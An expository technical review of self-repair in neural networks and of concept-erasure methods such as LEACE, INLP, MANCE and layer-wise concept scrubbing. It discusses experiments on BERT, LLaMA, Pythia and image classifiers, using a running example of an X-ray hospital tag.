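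Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They define self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct word's score minus the drop in that score when the head is deleted. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes deleting a head raised the score.

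Part of the repair requires no later layer to do anything different. Deleting a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation before the output step leaves everything else slightly larger. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after the deletion, and D is the head's direct effect, which the deletion reduces to zero, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × D

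Suppose the original score is 15, D is 0.5, and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This loss is less than half the expected 0.5, even though no component has replaced the head.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They consider the figure rough because the ratio varies erratically and they had to cap it between 0 and 100%. The cleanest evidence comes from the last layer of Pythia-160M. Its attention and MLP branches run in parallel, so neither branch comes after the attention heads, and any repair must come from the rescaling.

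Rushing and Nanda also suggest why some heads take over. Several heads at different depths may be able to perform the same task, and the first to do so may also signal that the task is done. Deleting that head would remove the signal, so a later head would perform the task. They call this account speculative and mention heads that it does not seem to fit.

### Is the response already there before the deletion?

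*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components responsible for "self-repair" mostly keep doing what they were already doing, rather than reacting to damage. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron always subtracts 70% of what the head adds. Together they contribute 0.3. Deleting the head removes both the 1.0 and the 0.7 subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The network appears to have repaired 70% of the damage, but the neuron is following the same rule as before.

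A single deletion can't distinguish this rule from an emergency response, because it shows the neuron at only one level of damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the level. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They paired each statement with one that differed in one detail and had the opposite truth value. They then set the core to a dose λ, where +1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between.

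The contribution of a later component r to the verdict was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later directions examined. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning they opposed the core. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B counted against the correct verdict by 2.1 when the core was intact, and supported it by up to 3.9 as the dose moved further from normal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at the half-steps well, whereas a component that switched on only after the core had failed would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise.

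The same scale shows the problem with comparing deletions. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on films with the hospital tag and 2 on the same films without it. The midpoint is 2.5, which is 0.5 from each value. Setting the neuron to zero moves it 2.5 below the midpoint, which is a dose of −5 for a tagged film. The deletion therefore sends a "no tag" signal five times as strong as any the network normally receives, rather than removing the signal. Some of the response that follows may be due to the size of this change.

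Erasers also differ in how far they move activations from the ones the later layers were trained on. An orthogonal projection sets the coordinate along u to zero, wherever the data lie. LEACE works relative to the mean activation, so in this one-dimensional example it would set every film's coordinate to 2.5 if half of the films carried the tag. Two edits that remove the same direction can therefore have different effects on the output.

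Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This does not refute the earlier estimate of 30%, because removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for another natural one doesn't necessarily do so.

The equation also accounts for re-derivation through the term "own", the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core. If "own" differs between true and false statements, the component gets information about the verdict by another route. In the X-ray network, an example would be a block that computes the tag from the way a hospital crops its films. The block would write the same amount whether or not an eraser had removed the tag earlier, so the tag would come back without any reaction to the edit.

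It is uncertain how far the argument extends. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a one-word answer, and chose later directions whose output vectors point to words about truth or falsehood. The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the rule on a well-studied task in which the model has to supply the right name.

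*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one by one. The heads that suppress copying gradually weakened until hardly any suppression remained, as expected if they oppose copying all the time. But some backup heads responded only when all ten retrieval heads were gone. Cutting just the direct path from the retrieval heads to these backup heads barely changed the backup heads' contribution. A fixed link between two components therefore can't explain their response, which must depend on something else that the deletion alters.

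### A restored output without a restored concept

Rescaling and weaker opposition can both raise a score again, but neither puts an erased concept back into the residual stream. A later head that performs the missing task might put it back. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't show whether the network replaces the missing features or only corrects the output, and they list a Hydra effect for features as an open question. Rushing and Nanda also measured only direct effects on the output.

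The reverse also happens. In Jiang's bracket task, an edit hurt the models' answers but left the target as readable as before. An experiment therefore needs to measure both the network's internal state and its answers. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models cope with corrupted text, records the accuracy of the final answer and how well the residual stream agrees with a reference at every layer.

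When the erased information is an artifact, such as a marker on an X-ray film, the useful measurement is how much the model's score changes when the artifact changes. Accuracy is the wrong measure because an edited classifier might diagnose pneumonia as well as before either because the marker information has returned or because the classifier now relies on the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues measured the change in score by swapping markers between films, and the same test works on an edited network.

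A second edit can then show whether the tag came back inside the network. Suppose adding the tag to a film raises the pneumonia score by 0.20, and erasing the tag at layer 12 reduces this effect to 0.02. Erasing it at layer 5 instead only reduces the effect to 0.18. The owner then keeps the edit at layer 5 and fits another eraser at layer 12, on the activations that the first edit changed.

| Edits | Effect of the tag on the score | Interpretation |
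|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 only | 0.02 | The tag's influence did not return |
| Layer 5 only, then layers 5 and 12 | 0.18, then 0.02 | The tag was present again at layer 12, and the score depended on it |
| Layer 5 only, then layers 5 and 12 | 0.18, then 0.18 | The influence passes both edits in a form or along a path that they miss |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that a second intervention can make backup heads much easier to identify. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for the task of supplying a name. Ranking heads by the damage from deleting each one in the intact model barely distinguishes these eight from the rest, with an AUC of 0.60. The AUC rises to 0.94 when heads are ranked by how much more each one matters after the three main heads are deleted.

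The two studies that erased part of speech at different depths of BERT edited only one layer in each run. Erasing it at both layer 5 and layer 11 in the same run would show whether BERT's answers survive the early edit because part of speech has returned or because the answers do not depend on it.

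## Erasing at every layer: the concept scrubbing procedure

After an edit at one layer, later layers can still compute the concept again. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed *concept scrubbing*, which applies a LEACE eraser at every layer. If one layer makes the concept linearly decodable again, the next eraser removes that linear information before the following layer can use it. How well this works depends on which activations each eraser was fitted to and where in the block it is applied.

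### Fitting the erasers in order

The procedure needs a sample of inputs and a concept label for each activation, such as the part of speech of each token or whether each film has the hospital tag. It then works through the network from the bottom:

1. Compute the activations that enter the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE to these activations and their labels, and store the eraser.
3. Replace the activations with their erased versions.
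4. Run the layer on the erased activations to get the input of the next layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every layer has an eraser at its input.

The edited network applies the stored erasers to new inputs in the same order. The loop ends after running the last layer, so no eraser acts on that layer's output. If the last layer re-derives the concept, it reaches the model's output step.

Each edit changes the activations that later layers produce. Belrose and colleagues therefore warn that the concept may not be fully erased by the easier method of running the unedited model once, fitting all the erasers to the recorded activations, and switching them on together.

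The earlier three-coordinate example shows how this can happen. The activation was (z, s, zs), where z is +1 for tagged films and −1 for untagged ones, and s is an independent sign. Suppose the next layer keeps the first coordinate and computes the absolute value of the sum of the other two. In the unedited network, its output is (1, 2) for tagged films and (−1, 0) for untagged ones. The group means differ by (2, 2), so an eraser fitted to these outputs removes variation along the direction (1, 1), measured from the overall mean (0, 1).

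The first layer's eraser sets z to zero, and the second layer's output then differs by (0, 2) instead. The second eraser, fitted to the old difference, removes only part of the new one:

| Activation at the second layer | Tagged films | Untagged films |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| First eraser only | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| First eraser, then a second one fitted to the unedited network | (−0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
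| First eraser, then a second one fitted to the erased activations | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each eraser works perfectly at its own layer when applied alone, but when both are applied, a linear probe can still fully read the tag. Fitting the second eraser to the activations produced with the first eraser applied fixes this.

Some image software uses the simpler method. *DetoxAI* (Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Python toolkit that reduces bias in trained image classifiers, with LEACE among its methods. The toolkit's code records activations from all the chosen layers of the unedited model, fits one eraser per layer, and then attaches them all. This is safe for a single layer, but with several layers a user should train new probes on the edited network, because the erasers may no longer fit the activations they receive.

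### Why INLP damages too much

Elazar and colleagues edited only one layer at a time because INLP removes so many dimensions. Belrose and colleagues say that applying INLP to several layers of a transformer makes the outputs "collapse into gibberish".

A rough calculation shows why. On BERT, INLP removed 360 of 768 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. Suppose edits of these sizes acted on the residual stream at all 12 layers, removing unrelated directions at each layer. A vector that entered at the bottom would keep on average (408/768)¹² of its squared length after the INLP edits, or 0.05%, and (751/768)¹² after the LEACE edits, or 76%. The actual loss would be smaller, because real subspaces overlap from layer to layer and the blocks keep writing new content. But even if INLP edited only what each block reads and left the stream unchanged, every block would have only about half of its usual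 input dimensions.

### Memory and computing costs

Fitting the erasers in order requires each layer's erased activations as input for the next layer. Belrose and colleagues stored these activations for the whole sample, which took up to 500 GB in their experiments. They could also be recomputed from the original text each time, but fitting the eraser at layer 20 would then require running the 19 layers below it again, and the total computation would grow with the square of the depth. For LLaMA 7B, one of the language models they scrubbed, which has 32 blocks, storing the activations requires 31 block runs over the sample, while recomputing them requires 0 + 1 + … + 31 = 496.

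Each eraser needs to be fitted only once. According to the package page for *concept erasure*, the code that Belrose and colleagues released, the memory needed for fitting grows with the square of the number of dimensions, but the memory for the finished eraser grows with the number of dimensions times the number of classes. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 18 tags, that product is about 74,000, compared with about 200 million weights in a block.

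Image networks can be harder to scrub than these figures suggest. DetoxAI joins the activations from all grid positions into one vector before fitting the eraser. In a standard 50-layer ResNet with 224-pixel images, the vector for the final grid has 100,352 dimensions, and its covariance matrix takes 40 GB at four bytes per number. After the first group of blocks, the vector has 802,816 dimensions and the matrix would take 2.6 TB. DetoxAI also uses 15,000 examples by default, far fewer than the number of dimensions, so an eraser can equalise the means on the fitting images and still leave a difference on new ones.

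Treating each grid position as a separate example, as language studies treat tokens, reduces the first of these layers to 256 dimensions. This weakens the guarantee, because the tagged and untagged averages are then made equal over all positions together but not at each position. A probe that uses only the corner with the metal token might still detect it.

### Scrubbing part of speech from seven language models

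Belrose and colleagues tested the procedure on three LLaMA models, from Meta, and four Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI. For Pythia, they used a held-out part of the Pile, the dataset those models were trained on. For LLaMA, they used RedPajama, a public reconstruction of its training data. They fitted the erasers for each model on 2²² tokens (about 4.2 million) and measured the model's predictions on another 2²². LLaMA 7B had 1,024 fitting tokens per dimension, so sampling error should be much less of a problem than with X-ray films.

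The texts had no part-of-speech labels, so the program spaCy assigned them. Random tagging errors would matter little. If spaCy randomly mislabels some nouns as verbs and some verbs as nouns, the averages for its "nouns" and "verbs" are mixtures of the true averages. Making these mixtures equal also makes the true averages equal, as long as the labels are better than chance. But systematic errors, such as a type of word that spaCy always mislabels, could leave a trace of the true part of speech.

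The researchers compared LEACE with two other edits. One was a control that removed a random subspace with as many dimensions as there were directions covarying with the tags. They drew a new subspace for each batch of text and removed it at every layer. The other was an older eraser, *spectral attribute removal* (SAL). Like LEACE, SAL removes every direction that covaries with the concept, but it doesn't adjust for correlations between the activation's coordinates and has no bias term to keep the mean unchanged.

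The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where an English letter takes up one byte. Lower is better. The unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores the context.

| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Unigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
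| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

An increase from 0.69 to 1.73 bits means that LLaMA 7B's typical probability for the correct next byte fell from 62% to 30%. The random edits had almost no effect except in Pythia 160M, which has the fewest dimensions and so loses the largest share of them. Belrose and colleagues conclude that these language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

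In BERT, by contrast, a LEACE edit to one of the early layers had only a mild effect. Repeated edits give later blocks less opportunity to restore the erased information, which may explain why scrubbing every layer had a larger effect. But the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and texts, and Belrose and colleagues did not run a single-layer edit on LLaMA or Pythia. The difference between the two effects therefore doesn't measure how much of the concept later layers would otherwise have restored.

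### Reliance or damage?

An eraser can raise a model's loss by more than is needed to erase the concept. SAL and LEACE both achieve linear guardedness at the points they edit, but SAL raised the loss of LLaMA 7B by 2.55 bits and LEACE by only 1.04. At least 1.51 bits of SAL's effect were therefore unnecessary for guarding the tags. Belrose and colleagues note that they would have overestimated the causal effect of part of speech if they had used only SAL. LEACE could also lead to an overestimate. It makes the smallest mean squared change to each activation, but even a small change can raise the loss a lot if later computations are sensitive to it.

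Three of the Pythia models did worse after LEACE than the unigram baseline. Missing information can't explain this by itself, because a predictor without any context can still reach 2.66 bits using token frequencies. To do worse, a model must put too much probability on wrong tokens. The edited blocks were therefore pushing the output layer toward wrong predictions. This misplaced probability accounts for at least 0.91 bits of the 2.93-bit increase for Pythia 6.9B, at least 0.54 of 2.58 bits for Pythia 12B, and at least 0.13 of 1.89 bits for Pythia 160M.

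These are lower bounds, since a model can be misled and still beat the baseline. The four models that beat it may also have been misled. The experiment measures how badly a network with fixed weights performs when certain directions no longer vary as they did in training. That is a form of reliance, but it gives little indication of how much worse the model would predict if it had learned to work without part of speech.

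Comparing the two model families suggests the same thing. LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B are similar in size, both have 32 blocks, and their losses before the edit were close. Yet LEACE raised Pythia's loss almost three times as much as LLaMA's. Part of speech is unlikely to be three times as useful to Pythia, although the two models were tested on different texts. The edit may disrupt Pythia's blocks more.

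The effect of model size is also hard to interpret. The LLaMA models lost 1.04, 1.18 and 1.34 bits, from smallest to largest, which could mean that larger models depend more on part of speech. But the three models have 32, 40 and 60 blocks, so the larger ones also received more edits. Among the Pythia models, the loss did not rise steadily with size.

The random control rules out the explanation that removing this many directions is harmful whatever they encode. As in the BERT experiments, though, it doesn't match the amount of variation along the removed directions. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a random control matched for energy in a single-layer test on BERT. Erasing negation at layer 11 brought matched pairs of sentences about 10% closer together, while the random edit had an effect of 0.1%. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the difference, but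 three of 11 checks that the edit affected only the intended concept failed. No one has reported an energy-matched control for the scrubbing of LLaMA and Pythia.

Adding the correct tags back to a scrubbed model, as Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did with BERT, would also help to separate the effect of the missing information from damage caused by the scrubbing. Belrose and colleagues themselves call for further validation on concepts much narrower than part of speech, with checks that the model's behaviour changes as expected. A hospital's tag would be one such concept.

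### Where the eraser acts

The algorithm as published differs from the experiment in an important detail. In the algorithm, the erased activation replaces the original, and the whole next layer runs on it. If we write N for normalisation, E for the eraser and F for a block's branch, one step in a transformer would be

h(l+1) = E(h(l)) + F(N(E(h(l))))

The skip connection then carries the erased activation. In the experiment, Belrose and colleagues applied the eraser to each block's input immediately after normalisation:

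h(l+1) = h(l) + F(E(N(h(l))))

In LLaMA and Pythia, the normalised copy of h(l) goes only to the branch. The skip connection carries the original h(l) past the eraser, so erasing from the copy would leave the residual stream unedited, as would any edit to a branch's input. The stream includes the token's input vector h(0), which identifies the word and so contains a lot of information about its part of speech.

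It makes sense to erase after normalisation because normalisation divides each activation by its own size, which can make equal averages unequal. Suppose the activation is (0, 1) for every untagged film, while for tagged films it is (1, 1) half the time and (−1, 1) the other half. Both groups have the average (0, 1), so the tag is linearly guarded. Dividing each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates turns the untagged vector into (0, 1.41) and leaves the tagged ones unchanged. The averages are now (0, 1.41) and (0, 1), and a linear reader can detect the tag again. An eraser placed after the division guards the vectors that the branch receives.

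The two placements thus protect different parts of the network:

| Part of the network | Erased activation replaces the stream | Erased copy goes only to the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at the start of a block | Guarded | Not edited |
| Input of the branch after normalisation | Not necessarily guarded | Guarded |
| Input of the output layer | Contains whatever the last block restores | Contains the whole unedited stream |

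Normalisation usually makes little difference to how easily probes can read grammar. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words in an unedited model. The best score was 0.7755 for probes trained on the stream and 0.7741 for those trained on the normalised copy. If part of speech behaves similarly, erasing it from the copy leaves a version in the stream that is about as easy to read as the one erased.

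The procedure also leaves a gap at the final normalisation, just before the output layer. Belrose and colleagues describe erasers at the inputs of the blocks, and their algorithm has one eraser per layer with none after the last, so neither covers the input to the output layer. Covering it would require one more eraser, fitted after the final normalisation.

The description also doesn't specify how many erasers each block has. A LLaMA block contains attention followed by an MLP, each with its own normalisation, and the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it. An eraser only at the start of the block would therefore miss what attention adds. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), for example, LEACE at block 1 lowered a linear probe's R² for a galaxy's spatial extent from 0.903 to about zero, but after the next attention step the extent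 was nearly as easy to decode as without the edit. That eraser targeted only the average over tokens, so attention may have used traces that remained in individual tokens.

The released code has separate versions for LLaMA and for GPT-NeoX, the architecture Pythia uses, because Belrose and colleagues found that each model family needed its own. Anyone adapting the code to a different network has to choose again where to place the erasers, and should check for any branch or output step that uses an unedited activation.

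The results for LLaMA and Pythia show that predictions get much worse when linear information about part of speech is missing from what the blocks read. They don't show that the models no longer contain that information. Showing that it is missing from the stream would require new probes on the stream itself, including at the point where the output layer reads it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), for instance, reports a linear probe on the encoder's final layer after scrubbing. Even a failed linear probe would not prove that the information is absent. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* describes its results with LEACE and INLP as reduced linear accessibility, not as the absence of the information.

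Placement is simpler in an X-ray classifier built as an original ResNet. After training, its batch normalisation uses the same fixed numbers for every film, so it can't make equal averages unequal. An eraser on the full sum after each block's ReLU therefore covers both the skip connection and the next convolution's input. The network ends by averaging over the grid and applying a linear classifier, so an eraser after the last block makes the average pneumonia score equal for tagged and untagged films in the fitting sample. If the tagged films include more pneumonia, the eraser also removes part of the true difference between the two groups of patients.

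## What erasure at every layer leaves behind

Concept scrubbing applies an eraser between blocks but not inside them. So even if no linear classifier can recover the hospital tag from a block's input, the block can recompute the tag in its hidden units and use it before the next eraser acts.

### Using the tag between two erasers

In the earlier three-coordinate example, erasure left two signs, s and zs, from which a nonlinear unit could recover the tag z. Add a third sign q, independent of both, which is +1 for films with a cloudy patch in the lung and −1 for clear films, with half the films in each group. Writing a for s + zs, a block with four ReLU units can compute

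w = ReLU(a + q − 2) + ReLU(−a + q − 2) − ReLU(a − q − 2) − ReLU(−a − q − 2)

For tagged films, a is 2 or −2 and w equals q. For untagged films, a and w are both 0. The block thus uses the cloudy patch only when the film has the tag. Since w averages 0 in both groups, the next LEACE eraser doesn't change it. If the pneumonia score depends on w, adding the tag to a cloudy film raises the score and adding it to a clear film lowers it, even though tagged and untagged films have the same average score.

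This example shows what a block could do, but training doesn't particularly favor this behavior if the erasers are added only afterward. The risk is greater if they are in place during training. *LEACE* suggests this as a possible next step, but warns that the optimizer might bypass the erasers by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

An eraser that also removed nonlinear traces would close this gap, but Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general one is practical. They cite earlier erasers based on kernels, where each kernel defines a family of nonlinear functions. Erasers fitted with one kernel worked poorly against readers that used another.

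### How far nonlinear erasers get

In *MANCE*, Avitan and colleagues aim for less than a guarantee. Their method repeatedly weakens whatever a nonlinear probe finds:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the activations.
2. For each activation, find the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest.
3. Keep only the part of that direction along which similar, unedited activations vary. This is meant to protect other information.
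4. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.
5. Repeat for 60 rounds, with a new probe every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes two directions in which the groups differ most in variance.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method on the middle layer of 13 language models, with three concepts: gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response. For each concept, they also measured a property that erasure should preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. They compared the erasers while allowing accuracy on that property to fall by at most 3 percentage points. New nonlinear probes beat the majority guess by an average of 18.6 points after LEACE, 13.8 after INLP and 0.0 after MANCE++. The MANCE++ average covers only the 37 of 39 combinations of model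 and concept in which it stayed within the limit. For iterative methods, the researchers picked the best round using the same test data as for the reported results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

Erasing a concept was harder when the property to preserve was correlated with it, as a diagnosis is with an artifact. Researchers tested the erasure of 40 facial attributes, one at a time, from CLIP's image vectors, allowing average accuracy on five other attributes to fall by at most 1 point. MANCE++ met this limit for 39 attributes when the other five were those least correlated with the erased one, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated.

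These results come from one type of probe, applied directly to the edited vectors. They don't show whether later blocks would restore the concept, or how the method would perform at every layer. Fitting MANCE++ to one layer was also slow, taking about eight minutes compared with four seconds for LEACE. At the same rate, fitting it to a 32-layer model would take more than four hours. Editing a new input also requires finding the nearest neighbours of each activation.

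### Checking a translation model after scrubbing

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka tested a scrubbed network for leftover information and unintended damage. They trained one small transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese and another to turn English sentences into logical formulas. Each had three encoder layers, which process the sentence, and three decoder layers, which produce the output.

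In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects or subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". The full translation model got 47.0% of the sentences exactly right when the phrase described an indirect object, and none when it described the subject. Kumon and Yanaka pruned the model's weights and found subnetworks that reached 91.4% for indirect objects and 57.0% for subjects.

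They then scrubbed either phrase boundaries or grammatical dependencies, using 9,000 labelled sentences to fit the erasers. The subnetworks' accuracy on the new sentence types fell to almost zero, except when they removed dependencies from the translation model. If the blocks could easily rebuild and use the syntax between erasers, accuracy should have stayed higher. So unless general damage caused the drop, it is evidence against extensive nonlinear recovery in this small model.

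Kumon and Yanaka trained a linear probe on the encoder's final layer to look for leftover syntax. In almost every case, it labelled all the words correctly in 0% of the test sentences, and the highest score was 9.7%. This measure is demanding, because a probe that was right on 60% of words, independently of one another, would label fewer than 1% of ten-word sentences perfectly. The result rules out a nearly perfect linear probe, but much partial information could remain.

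To look for damage, they trained another linear classifier on the same layer to translate individual content words, a task that requires no syntax. The table shows how often it translated every content word in a sentence correctly.

| Network | Before scrubbing | Phrase boundaries removed | Dependencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90.1% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Subnetwork for indirect objects | 87.9% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
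| Subnetwork for subjects | 88.0% | 81.2% | 88.2% |

Most information about word meaning survived. The largest drop was 6.8 points, and scores varied by several points between the three training runs. But a new classifier on the encoder's output can't show whether the original decoder could still use that information.

Kumon and Yanaka also erased narrower concepts, one of which looks like an artifact of the training data. The data linked descriptive phrases to direct objects, and the subnetwork for subjects had apparently overfitted to this pattern. Erasing only the phrase boundaries involved in the pattern considerably improved accuracy on sentences whose subjects had descriptive phrases, especially in the logical-formula task.

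Another narrow erasure is harder to interpret. Removing boundary information only for descriptions of indirect objects did less harm than removing all phrase boundaries. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork partly used a method that does not depend on syntax. The subnetwork's blocks may instead have rebuilt the narrow concept from the other boundary information, which this erasure left in place.

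### Other token positions and untreated depths

An edit at every depth can still miss information at other token positions. Rupa and Andy found this when they tried to hide Pythia-70M's memorization signal, which had partly recovered after their edit at a single depth. Instead of inserting erasers, they trained a small set of additional weights, so that the network itself would stop producing the signal. The training penalty was the average, over six depths d and all pairs i of a memorized text and its paraphrase, of

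(w_d · [h_d(memorized text i) − h_d(paraphrase i)])²

Here w_d is the direction a linear probe uses at depth d, and h_d is the activation at the last token. Rupa and Andy found new probe directions every 25 steps because they moved during training. A second term in the objective preserved the model's performance on ordinary text.

After this training, the model's typical probability for each token of the memorized texts fell to about 4% of its former value. But the penalty had covered only the last token. A new linear probe that used the average activation over all tokens had accuracies of 0.914, 0.940 and 0.955 at depths three to five.

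Rupa and Andy then applied the same penalty to the averaged activations. The linear probe's accuracy at these depths fell to between 0.548 and 0.568, but the best nonlinear classifier still scored between 0.702 and 0.789. Accuracy at the last depth was 0.929. The new penalty raised the loss on ordinary text by a further 0.324 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The sample included only seven memorized texts. The accuracies were also calculated after reversing the answers of any probe that was usually wrong, which raises the score expected by chance. With seven texts, an uninformative probe would average 0.656. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels, the best score across five depths exceeded 0.929 about one time in 20, so the 0.929 at the last depth is only moderate evidence that the signal survived there.

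Untreated depths can also keep the signal. In Mistral-7B, a larger language model, Rupa and Andy applied the penalty at five of the 33 depths. Probe accuracy at those five fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.500 and 0.714, but the highest accuracy at the untreated depths was still 0.881.

### When a probe is always wrong

In one test of the trained Pythia-70M, a new probe misclassified every text, so reversing its answers would make them all correct. An auditor who saw only the accuracy of 0 might conclude that the signal was gone. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. When a small test model was compared with nine edited versions of it, this correction changed the highest score only for the three versions edited with their training method, in one case from 0.650 to 0.811.

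They interpret the score of 0 to mean that training reversed the signal without removing it, but the testing procedure could also explain it. Each probe learned from all the texts except one and then classified that one. If the memorized texts had all moved to the opposite side of their paraphrases, a new probe would have learned the new arrangement and scored 1. For every probe to score 0, each text must differ from its paraphrase in the opposite way to the pattern the probe learned from the other texts.

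Balancing the group averages can produce this pattern. Suppose that along some direction, the memorized text is 1 unit higher than its paraphrase in one pair and 1 unit lower in another, so the average difference is zero. A probe trained on either pair gets the other wrong, so its accuracy is 0 and its corrected accuracy is 1. But no single threshold on this direction works for both pairs, and reversing the probe's predictions might not work on a third pair.

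Rupa and Andy's penalty pushes the differences toward zero on the same texts they later test, so this effect could explain some of the reversal. An accuracy far below chance shows that the labels still affect the activations, but not that a usable common signal remains. Training and testing the probe on films not used to fit the erasers would show whether one remains for the hospital tag.

### Losing the diagnosis along with the tag

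Repeated erasure can also remove information the classifier needs. Suppose half the films carry the tag, and pneumonia appears on 60% of tagged films and 20% of untagged ones. The activation has one coordinate for the tag and another, y, which is 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for those without it.

LEACE subtracts a multiple of the best linear prediction of the tag. At the first layer, the tag's own coordinate predicts the tag perfectly, so LEACE lowers y by 0.2 on tagged films and raises it by 0.2 on untagged ones. Tagged and untagged films now both average 0.4. But y is 0.8 or 1.2 for sick patients and −0.2 or 0.2 for healthy ones, so it still separates them.

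Suppose the next layer turns these values back into 1 and 0. Then y again averages 0.6 for tagged films and 0.2 for untagged films, but the tag's own coordinate is gone. The best linear prediction of the tag now comes from the diagnosis, so the second eraser sets y to 0.4 for every film, which removes the diagnosis. Real activations usually contain other traces of the tag, which would make the loss smaller. Fitting the erasers on a sample with equal pneumonia rates in the tagged and untagged groups would prevent the loss in this example, because y would have the same average in both.

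Language models show a similar loss with gender. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to stop models from choosing pronouns by stereotype (a salesperson is "he") while preserving factual gender (a king is "he"). They applied LEACE to the weights of 12 of the upper feed-forward layers in Llama 2 13B. The effect of stereotypes on the model's choice of pronoun fell from 0.244 to 0.098, but the effect of factual gender also fell, from 0.322 to 0.159.

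A version designed to preserve factual gender left the two effects at 0.119 and 0.206. Even this version removed 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender in each edited layer, and about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, hardly changed under either version (19.68 before the edits, 19.67 and 19.90 after), so a general performance test would not have revealed the loss.

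Damage also grows with the number of directions removed at each depth. Rupa and Andy edited the weights of a four-layer model to stop it from reciting nine short strings it had memorized. They then removed several probe directions at every depth, training a new probe after each removal. The model's perplexity was 1.403 before any edit.

| Directions removed at each depth | Highest probe accuracy | Perplexity |
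|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.901 |
| 5 | 0.828 | 1.815 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 2.091 |
| 20 | 0.678 | 4.579 |
| 30 | 0.656 | 8.670 |

Erasing the first five directions did not raise perplexity, but going from 10 directions to 30 quadrupled it. Without a comparison with random directions, it is unclear how much of this increase comes from the content of the directions and how much from their number.

### Choosing layers in work on gender bias

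The most direct comparisons of one layer with all layers come from early work on gender bias. In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) fine-tuned five small language models to make the vectors of words such as "doctor" perpendicular to those of gendered words. They applied this objective to the first layer, the last layer or all layers. They then measured gender associations at every layer with three tests, on which a score of 0 means no bias. The table gives the mean absolute value of the three scores, each first averaged over the layers.

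| Model | First layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| ALBERT | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| DistilBERT | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| ELECTRA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that removing bias reliably requires treating every layer. The advantage over treating a single layer was large in ALBERT, but in BERT treating only the last layer worked equally well. Treating all layers lowered performance only slightly more than treating one. In BERT, the average score on five language tasks was 75.8 before the edit and between 74.9 and 75.2 afterwards, whichever layers were treated. However, an objective at the last layer can also change the weights of all earlier layers, so this comparison is weaker evidence about where to place an eraser.

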